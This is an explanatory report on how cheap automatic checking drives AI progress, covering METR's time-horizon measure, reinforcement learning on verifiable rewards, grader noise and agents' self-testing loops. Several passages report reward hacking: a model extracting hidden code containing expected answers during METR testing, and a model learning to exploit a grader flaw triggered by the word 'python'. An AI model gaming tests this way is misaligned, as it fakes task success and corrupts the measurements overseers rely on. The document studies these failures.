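# Cheap checking and the growth of AI task horizons

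## What a task horizon measures, and what it means for work to be checkable

Large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have made much of their recent progress in mathematics and computer programming, where a program can often check within seconds whether an answer is right. Several researchers think AI capability grows fastest where output is easy to check, because developers can train a model against automatic checks and the model can later use such checks to find and correct its own mistakes. This matters for forecasting because the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, is based almost entirely on software tasks, yet people often read its trend as a forecast for work in general.

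### The 50% time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in March 2025 because ordinary benchmarks become less useful as models improve. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and once models solve nearly all of them, its scores no longer show which model is better. METR wanted one scale that could measure both the weak models of 2019 and the strong ones of today, and it chose human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

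To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt it as quickly as they can. The length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks. The people they timed were new to each task. When METR gave contractors some of its own internal software issues, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a capable new hire two hours, and may take someone who knows the project much less.

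Next come the models. METR runs each model on each task several times (about eight in the 2025 paper), inside software that gives the model tools and lets it work step by step. A grader, meaning whatever scores an attempt, marks each run as a success or a failure. Where a task yields a score on a sliding scale, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the results:

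p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of task length changes the bracket by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

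Suppose an imaginary model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.7, with logarithms to base 2 so that each doubling of task length is one step. A 30-minute task is two doublings below the horizon. Multiplying 2 by the slope gives 1.4, which corresponds to a predicted success rate of 80%. An 8-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the product is −1.4 and the predicted success rate is 20%. The model's 80% horizon, the task length at which its predicted success rate is 80%, is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At six times shorter, the slope would be about 0.54, and the predicted success rates for the 30-minute and 8-hour tasks would be roughly 75% and 25%.

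The curve doesn't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new readings, gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model whose horizon METR first put at around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also does not measure how long a model can run unattended. Models that succeed at a task are typically several times faster than the people METR timed. Combining short tasks does not make a longer one, either. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour work, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

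### The tasks behind the number

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks of one minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which take 1 to 30 seconds, so that it could measure old models. In one of the shortest tasks, the model picks which of four file names is a shell script. In a nine-minute task, it finds and fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it rewrites part of a program that tests trading strategies and tries to make the program 30 times faster without breaking anything. A program can score all of these tasks.

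David Rein, a co-author of the 2025 paper, explained why METR built the suite this way in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. He said the dangers METR worries about most depend on skill in software, cybersecurity and AI research. Developers had also concentrated on these fields. Work in them is easier to measure too, because a program can check code, whereas nobody can easily write a program that decides whether a short story is good. Rein called the objection that this choice overstates what AI can do elsewhere "basically a legitimate concern".

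METR acknowledges that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for value judgements. Nathan Witkin quotes this in *Against the METR graph*, a hostile critique of the whole measure, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since a model that can finish a day of well-specified programming is plainly different from one that can finish a minute of it. But he raises a serious problem for the claim that AI improves faster at checkable work. A suite made up only of tasks that a program can score includes no other work for comparison, so even a steep trend on it cannot by itself show that the claim is true.

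### Where the measured horizons stand

Kwa and colleagues found that the frontier horizon doubled every 207 days (about seven months) between 2019 and early 2025. The 80% horizon doubled at nearly the same rate. In January 2026 METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. METR used it to re-measure 14 models, five of which appear here.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
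|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The doubling time, the calendar time the horizon takes to double, depends on the start date chosen. In METR's January figures, it was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold in a year, compared with about 17-fold for one that doubles every 89 days. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With the old suite, it was 165 days since 2023, rather than 131.

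In 2026 the models began to outgrow the suite. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR can estimate a horizon only if a model fails some tasks and passes others, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest ones. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June grading also became a problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's many attempts to cheat, which included extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

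METR's next update, published on 20 November 2026, reported that capabilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on skills that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found some capabilities still growing exponentially. The only figures found for the new level are third-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate, a tenfold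 increase in a year, is plausible because it falls between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, but the "work week" is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The estimated growth rate of task horizons is probably more reliable than the estimated horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, redid METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all off by as much as individual people differ from one another. The doubling time could also change if METR's stronger professionals took the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

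### Checking compared with doing

Work is checkable if a grader, usually a program, can score the result quickly, cheaply and reliably. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei arranged tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do.

A Sudoku puzzle is much easier to check than to solve. Solving it means trying many candidates against many constraints, while checking a filled-in grid only takes a quick look along its rows, columns and boxes. Wei's example of a task that takes about as much work to check as to do is adding two 900-digit numbers. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. A writer can produce an essay faster than anyone can verify all its statements. A new diet, such as Wei's example of eating only bison and broccoli, takes seconds to propose and years to test on a population.

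The ratio is a little misleading on its own. A computer adds two 900-digit numbers almost instantly, so the sum is checkable even though checking saves no labour. A project that takes ten years to carry out and six months to evaluate has a very favourable ratio but would still make a poor training exercise, because training depends mostly on the absolute time and effort that one more check takes. Wei's conditions for an ideal task include a check that takes a few seconds.

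Wei observes that preparation can make a task far easier to check. A competition mathematics problem may be hard to mark from scratch, but anyone with the answer key can mark a final answer at sight. Reading a stranger's code for errors is tedious, but a test suite with good coverage runs in moments and works equally well for the next thousand attempts. Preparation sometimes helps only in part. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones settles many answers at once, but obscure ones still have to be looked up. Preparation hardly helps with the diet, because there is no answer key until somebody has run the trial.

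Whether a task is checkable therefore depends on its grader as well as the task itself, and graders have faults that take a lot of work to fix. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53 others, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring function had errors, or the task was easy to "reward-hack", meaning that a model could score well without doing what the task was for. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was also reward hacking, on tasks that METR had already inspected. So even when a task is cheap to check, passing the check may not show that a model can do the work the task is supposed to represent.

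### The claim and its parts

Wei turned this ordering into what he calls verifier's law: the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He went further and predicted that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He also expected a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. His use of "proportional" is loose, since he gives no unit for measuring either ease of training or verifiability.

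Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar claim in November 2025, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Karpathy argued that developers now produce programs nobody could write by hand, by stating an objective and letting training search for a neural network that meets it. He therefore called verifiability the "most predictive feature" of a task or job, by which he meant how far an AI can practise it. To practise, the model must be able to start afresh, make a great many attempts, and have them rewarded automatically.

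Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. This supports the law less than it seems to because, as he notes, a benchmark that was hard to verify would be unlikely to become popular. AI has therefore succeeded on many checkable tasks but has been tested on very few others, which is the same gap as in METR's original suite.

Wei and Karpathy's claim also combines assertions that need separate evidence. One, which both men state outright, is that a model learns a task faster in training when a grader can score its attempts automatically.

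Neither Wei nor Karpathy mentions time horizons in these passages, and a model could become excellent at short problems but still fail at long ones. Linking faster training to longer horizons therefore takes a further argument about how an agent (a model that acts step by step with tools) can use a check in the middle of a job. METR's description of a typical multi-hour task suggests why such checks could matter. The agent debugs a complex system, and each repair exposes new problems that make sense only in light of what it has already tried. If the agent can run the program after each repair, it can see right away whether the repair worked.

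The last part is that AI should lag on hard-to-check work, either by being worse at it or by improving at it more slowly. This is the least secure of the three parts because it depends on transfer, meaning how much training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Rein thought that if the methods developers use on software are general, extending them to other work might be relatively easy. The lag could be a level gap or a rate gap. With a level gap, the horizon on hard-to-check work is shorter by a constant factor. If horizons double every four months, a horizon eight times shorter stays one year behind. With a rate gap, the horizon on hard-to-check work doubles more slowly, so the delay grows every year.

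## How automatic checks turn into skill during training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which produces a base model. That text contains good and bad ways of solving most kinds of problem, and this stage of training does little to favor the good ones. In reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model then makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes the kind of attempt that scored well more likely. Developers adopted RLVR so widely that Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, called it the "de facto new major stage" of training.

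### One round of training

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a training round into sampling, scoring, comparison within a group, and an update. For a competition mathematics problem, the model writes several independent attempts, with enough randomness that they differ. The grader extracts each final answer, compares it with the answer key, and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It ignores the reasoning, so an attempt that reaches the right answer by a bad argument still earns a 1. For a programming problem, the grader would run the code against a test suite.

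A widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, m is the group's mean reward, s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread around m, and A is the attempt's advantage. The update adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make attempts with a positive advantage a little more likely and attempts with a negative advantage a little less likely.

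If 2 of 8 attempts pass, the mean is 0.25. Under the definition in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training a reasoning model, the standard deviation s is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing attempt gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

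If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the round, although the developer has paid for eight attempts. *RePO* (2025), which proposes a modified method, lists this as a weakness of GRPO on tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 92% of groups. So even with a good grader, the model must sometimes succeed in order to learn. In Rad and colleagues' idealized model of the process, which assumes a perfect grader, the chance of success, p, rises at a speed proportional to (p(1 − p))^1.5. By that formula, learning is about 127 times slower at a 1% success rate than at 50%.

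### Wei's five conditions

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on, and each corresponds to something in this loop.

| Wei's condition | Quantity in the loop | Effect if the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | The reward itself | Graders disagree about which attempts deserve a 1 |
| Fast to verify | Time per round | Training waits for the grader in every round |
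| Scalable to verify | Attempts graded at once | Groups shrink, or the round covers fewer problems |
| Low noise | Difference in average reward between right and wrong attempts | The update needs more attempts to find the right direction |
| Continuous reward | Spread of rewards within a group | A group of equally failed attempts teaches nothing |

Speed and scale matter because training repeats the loop many times. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested a coding model that had gone through 832 rounds of RLVR. Waiting five seconds per round for the grader would add about 70 minutes to that training, and waiting a day per round would add more than two years. In one of their own experiments, each round had 1,024 attempts to grade, eight at each of 128 problems. A person who spent ten minutes on each attempt would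 need about 170 hours to grade one round. At that batch size, grading 832 rounds would take about 142,000 hours, or a year's work for 70 people.

Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack a continuous reward, but says that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples produces one. That average gives a smooth score for the whole model, but it doesn't meet his condition, which is about ranking several solutions to a single problem. If eight solutions to one problem all fail, they all score zero and can't be ranked. Partial credit helps with this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on short programming problems with three tests each, and the reward was the share of tests passed. A program that passed one test could then outrank one that passed none, even though both were wrong.

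### What a noisy grader costs

Let a be the chance that the grader passes a wrong attempt, and b the chance that it fails a right one. A right attempt then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong attempt earns a, so the difference is:

(1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same result as a linear equation, in which the average noisy reward equals (1 − a − b) times the true reward, plus a. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant a and leaves only the factor 1 − a − b. The factor is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that grades at random, from which the model learns nothing. If the factor is negative, the grader gives wrong answers higher rewards on average than right ones, and training makes the model worse.

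Suppose the model is right half the time. If the grader passes 10% of wrong attempts and fails 10% of right ones, the training signal is 0.8 times its full strength. If both error rates are 40%, it is 0.2 times its full strength, a quarter as strong. Half of all attempts pass in both cases, because the false passes and false fails cancel out, so the chance variation in rewards is the same. Averaging over n attempts reduces that variation by a factor of √n, so training with 40% error rates takes about 16 times as many attempts to make up for the weaker signal. This is approximate, since it treats the whole spread of rewards as noise.

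Rad and colleagues get a milder result because their model assumes enough attempts to average out chance. At a 50% pass rate, it predicts that learning with the worse grader runs at a quarter of the speed. It also predicts that the AI being trained eventually reaches the same accuracy as with an error-free grader, as long as the factor is above zero.

Real graders differ a good deal on this measure. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one rule-based checker failed 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones, a factor of 0.90. A language model grader failed 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones, a factor of 0.50. By the same square rule, it would need about three times as many attempts as the rule-based checker. Rule-based checkers do worse outside mathematics. On general-science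 questions they recognized only 35% to 58% of correct answers, mostly because correct answers can take many forms.

Plesner and colleagues tested how well training works when the grader makes errors. They trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 374 Python problems and reversed the grader's results for whole groups of attempts. With no reversals, the model's score on separate problems rose from 0.487 to about 0.89. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of that, although the confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 30% the loss was about two points, and at 40% performance fell substantially.

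Reversing the verdicts on a whole group does fairly little damage because it only flips the sign of that group's update, and the correct updates outnumber the flipped ones. Errors on single attempts or tests did more damage. Gupta and Joshi found that a 10% rate of such errors lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, though most of those runs had only one or two repetitions. Tolerance also depends on the model. One Qwen model still reached 72% on MATH-500 when the grader reversed its verdicts on 40% of questions, compared with 76% without noise, but a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%.

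*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes the opposite view from Plesner and colleagues, but it focuses on a different error, wrong answer keys. It argues that these are a lasting problem, whereas engineers can often repair a faulty checker. A wrong key produces the same wrong verdict every time its question comes up, so more attempts don't average out the error. When the keys consisted entirely of the model's own wrong answers, the trained model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500.

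Grader errors are most dangerous when a model can learn to cause them. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers built a grader that wrongly passed answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The factor 1 − a − b does not account for this danger, because it assumes that errors don't depend on what the model writes. A grader with a low error rate at the start of training can still ruin the training if the model finds the few wrong answers that pass.

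### Why long tasks strain even a perfect grader

A pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in a perfect verdict is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An error-free pass/fail grader conveys 1 bit per attempt at a 50% pass rate, 0.81 bits at 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%. Grading errors reduce this. At a 50% pass rate, a grader that wrongly fails 10% of correct attempts and wrongly passes 10% of incorrect ones conveys 0.53 bits per attempt. If both error rates are 40%, it conveys 0.03 bits, about 18 times less, which is close to the factor of 16 from the rougher calculation.

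The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula. A one-minute task yields 480 verdicts in the time an eight-hour task yields one. GRPO also gives every part of an attempt the same advantage. If a model does seven hours of good work and then deletes the wrong file, the update discourages the good work along with the mistake. Over many attempts, this misplaced blame would average out, because the good work would turn up more often in successes than in failures. But many attempts are hard to run on long tasks, because each one takes so much time and compute.

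A longer task is also harder to finish. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a "Multiplicative Barrier", by which the chance of success falls exponentially as a chain of reasoning gets longer. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time but 500 steps only 0.7% of the time. On the 500-step task, about 95% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, so the model would learn nothing from them.

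METR's success curves fall more gently than this. At four times its 50% horizon, a model with a slope of 0.7 succeeds 20% of the time, so 83% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success. A developer could therefore train on tasks well beyond the model's current horizon, and each gain would bring longer tasks within reach. Using the average success rate makes this estimate a little too high, though, because a model would fail every attempt at some tasks near its horizon, as GPT-5 did on a third of them.

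Grading each step separately should in principle supply more information per attempt. *RLVR Beyond Math and Code* (Mitra, 2026), a blog post on the method's limits, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek found step-by-step graders added too little in large-scale training to justify their cost. Mitra suspects they would help more in fields where a model starts out weaker than in mathematics.

### How much computing power the training takes

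Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has tried to measure the combined effect of these inefficiencies. He first estimated that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing as next-word prediction does. In a later essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he compares two ways of using more computing power, or compute: for RL training, or for inference, the work a model does when it answers. Extra inference compute mostly lets the model reason at greater length. He estimates that RL compute must grow about 10,000-fold to give the same improvement as a 100-fold rise in inference compute.

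His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Both lines are nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, but the RL line is half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. A later OpenAI chart, which covers training from o1 through o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

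Ord finds the same pattern in how much text the models need to write. With about ten times the RL training, o3 matched o1's scores using roughly a third as many tokens, the word fragments models write in. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3. That would fit the pattern if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL training as o3, but OpenAI hasn't published how much it had. All of this evidence comes from one company, and the training curves cover only one kind of exam.

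Expanding RL was cheap at first because developers had spent so little on it. A tenfold increase from 1% of the cost of pre-training (the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word) raises the total training bill by less than a tenth. Once RL and pre-training cost the same, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the bill by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that it had spent as much on RL as on pre-training for its Grok 4 model. Ord concluded in November 2025 that RL might bring another jump or two beyond GPT-5, but that expanding it further would no longer be cheap.

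Critics replied that xAI's chart has no numbers on it, and that RL for language models is new enough that a better recipe could change the ratio. Others answered that nobody can forecast when such a recipe will arrive. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, and their results give the critics little support. With all six, the trained model's accuracy on one attempt was 42.6 to 43.9 points below what the base model could reach in 256 attempts. But they made the comparison on one small model with a fixed set of problems, and developers can also improve the problems.

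A year after Ord's conclusion, METR was still reporting rapid growth in capabilities. Ord expected further gains from longer reasoning, so this growth doesn't refute his ratio, but it is evidence against reading the ratio as a forecast that progress would soon stall. The ratio also makes automatic grading more important. If attempts stay the same length, 10,000 times as much RL means roughly 10,000 times as many attempts to grade, which is practical with a test suite but not with a panel of experts.

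### New ability or more reliable ability

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve problems that were beyond the base model or only makes it more reliable at problems the base model could already solve occasionally. To tell these apart, they use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all.

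Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and after training it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%, because the base model would probably have solved B at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, using open models with up to 32 billion weights. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models caught up and passed them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.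 A model given 256 attempts can guess some answers correctly by luck, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

Rad and colleagues' mathematical model gives a reason to expect this. In it, a problem with no chance of success stays that way, because there is never a successful attempt to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the same explanation, but argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can get past the limit. Rad and colleagues' model also treats each problem separately. In a real network, all problems share the same weights, so practice on one can raise the chance of success on another from nearly zero to a level that training can use.

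The most direct evidence that this happens comes from *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), which reports that a "non-trivial fraction" of the problems a base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RLVR. The overall pass@256 didn't show this gain because the model lost the ability to solve other problems as training went on. On this account, the total falls because developers train for too long on problems the model already handles, and the model may still have learned to solve new ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also treats the losses as a separate problem. Most of the benefit of its modified training method came from preserving the model's ability to solve problems that the base model could sometimes solve.

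Mitra's account of another measure, which counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, offers some support. He reports that trained models keep an advantage over base models on this measure even at very high k. He concludes that most of the gain is faster search and a smaller part is new ability.

Two papers from November 2026 argue that RL training makes models more reliable rather than giving them new abilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL training, reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that RLVR lets a model solve "essentially no problems" that it couldn't already solve. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-weight model through 13 stages of training on GSM8K. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%,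 and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They read this as proof that the knowledge was already there. For most of the problems it was, but new ability would also raise pass@256, and the rise is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw.

Most of the measured gain is therefore probably in reliability, but the claim that RLVR adds nothing new is too strong. The experiments also use fairly small models and single-answer problems, without tools or long projects. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that more training, or training in which a model acts and gets responses over many turns, might produce new abilities.

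Better reliability alone can greatly lengthen a time horizon. METR scores each run separately, so a horizon reflects pass@1 and wouldn't show a fall in pass@256. The earlier model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. If training halves its error rate, so that it gets 99.5% of steps right, that number doubles to about 138, even though the model hasn't learned any new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* similarly argues that better use of existing skills can open up problems previously out of reach. Real tasks are less regular. A constant error rate would make the 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR found it four to six times shorter.

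If RLVR adds only reliability, it can't extend horizons further once a model nearly always does what its base model could do occasionally. Further growth then has to come from better base models or from distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike RLVR, raised pass@k across the whole range of k. If RLVR also adds ability, horizons on checkable work can keep growing as long as developers can supply harder problems with accurate graders.

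The two answers also suggest different gaps between checkable and hard-to-check work. Better base models should help with both kinds of work, so a bounded gain in reliability on checkable work would tend to produce a level gap, while new abilities that build up only where graders exist would tend to produce a rate gap. The published experiments fit a level gap somewhat better, but none of them measured work that takes a person hours.

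## How checks let an agent finish longer tasks

Checks help during training, when they are used to grade a model's attempts, and they still help once the model is in use and its weights are fixed. An agent writing a program can run a test suite, see which tests fail, change the code and run the suite again, repeating this hundreds of times before it submits anything. The tests may come with the task, or the agent may write them. The agent still makes as many mistakes per step, but it fixes more of them before submitting, so it can finish longer tasks.

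### A simple model of error and repair

The earlier example of an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time assumed that it can't recover from a mistake. To add recovery, let p be the chance of an error at each of a task's n steps, and suppose that checks catch a share d of the errors and that the agent repairs every error they catch. As before, a single error left in the finished work is enough to fail. Each step then leaves a lasting error with probability p(1 − d), and the chance of success is:

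P = (1 − p(1 − d))^n

Setting P to one half and solving for n gives the 50% horizon in steps, N:

N ≈ 0.69 / (p(1 − d))

The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, and the approximation is close when p is small. With an error rate of 1% per step, the horizon depends on d as follows.

| Share of errors caught (d) | Lasting errors per 10,000 steps | 50% horizon (steps) | Gain over no checking |
|---|---|---|---|
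| 0 | 100 | 69 | none |
| 0.5 | 50 | 138 | 2-fold |
| 0.75 | 25 | 277 | 4-fold |
| 0.9 | 10 | 690 | 10-fold |
| 0.95 | 5 | 1,390 | 20-fold |
| 0.99 | 1 | 6,930 | 100-fold |

Checks that catch and repair a share d of errors multiply the horizon by 1/(1 − d), so halving the share they miss doubles the horizon. Going from no checks to catching half of all errors has this effect, and so does going from catching 90% to 95%. As d approaches 1, the horizon grows without limit, and an agent that found and repaired every error could finish a task of any length, given enough time and money. The gains from better training and better checking multiply. If training halves the error rate to 0.5% and checks catch 95% of errors, the horizon is about 2,770 steps.

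The model assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent, and that repairs take no extra steps and never go wrong. If each repair instead takes 10 extra steps, with the same risk of new errors and the same chance of catching them, the agent's horizon at d = 0.95 falls only from about 1,390 steps of the original task to about 1,250. At 50 steps per repair, it falls to about 740. Above 105 steps per repair, each repair leads on average to more than one further repair, and the agent may never finish. The loop therefore works best when a failed test also shows roughly where the fault is.

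There are also errors that the agent's own tests can't catch. If the agent misreads a requirement, it may write the wrong code and then a test that expects the wrong result. If 2% of errors are like this, d can't rise above 0.98, and the horizon can't exceed 50 times its unchecked length, or about 3,470 steps. A second test suite helps to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. Two independent suites that each catch 90% of errors would together miss only 1%, but two suites written by the same model probably share many of its misreadings.

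### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued in April 2026 that this loop explains why AI had begun to complete very large software projects. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), he says he had overlooked that easy checking helps both in training and while the AI works on the task. The AI can build a test suite and then spend a very long time using it to improve its program. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because the tests reveal it and the AI tries something else.

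Greenblatt ranks tasks by who can check them. In his ranking, AI does best when the agent can easily check its own work, worse when only the developer can easily score the result, and worst when nobody can easily check it. An example of the middle group might be predicting the outcome of a laboratory experiment that the developer has already run. The developer can grade thousands of predictions, but the agent has nothing to test them against. Greenblatt thinks performance drops much more between the first and second groups than between the second and third. If he is right, checking during the task matters more for horizons than automatic grading in training. The ranking is his impression, though, and he gives no measurements for the three groups.

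His main estimate is that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's task suite, though he finds well over 100 times plausible too. He had expected it to be about 4 times longer. He counted this as a clear error in his earlier predictions, and it helped persuade him to shorten his AI timelines. The estimate assumes that the AI's budget roughly matches what a human would cost for the same work.

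A program can score METR's tasks too, so the 20-fold gap is between sets of checkable tasks, not between software and, say, management. Greenblatt attributes most of the gap to how far the agent can check and improve its work step by step, and to METR's remaining unsolved tasks being less typical of software engineering. He doubts the cause is simply that METR ran the models with poor tools, though he thinks better tools would help somewhat.

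In the error-and-repair model, a 20-fold gap means that agents miss 20 times as large a share of their errors on METR's tasks as on easily checked ones. If they caught 50% of their errors on METR's tasks, they would have to catch 97.5% on the easily checked tasks. With the 4-fold gap he had expected, they would have to catch 87.5%. A fairly small misjudgement of how well agents catch their errors can therefore produce a large misjudgement of the horizon.

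Twenty times METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 240 hours, or six 40-hour work weeks. That is near the bottom of Greenblatt's range for public models in March 2026, which ran from a month to several years. The range was wide because little had been measured.

### The runs behind the estimate

Greenblatt had seen several demonstrations, including unpublished results from other groups, and had run his own. He built software that coordinates many AI agents and gave it two large software projects, each of which he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. He judged that the agents completed 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One project came close to beating a commercial program in some respects but had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind.

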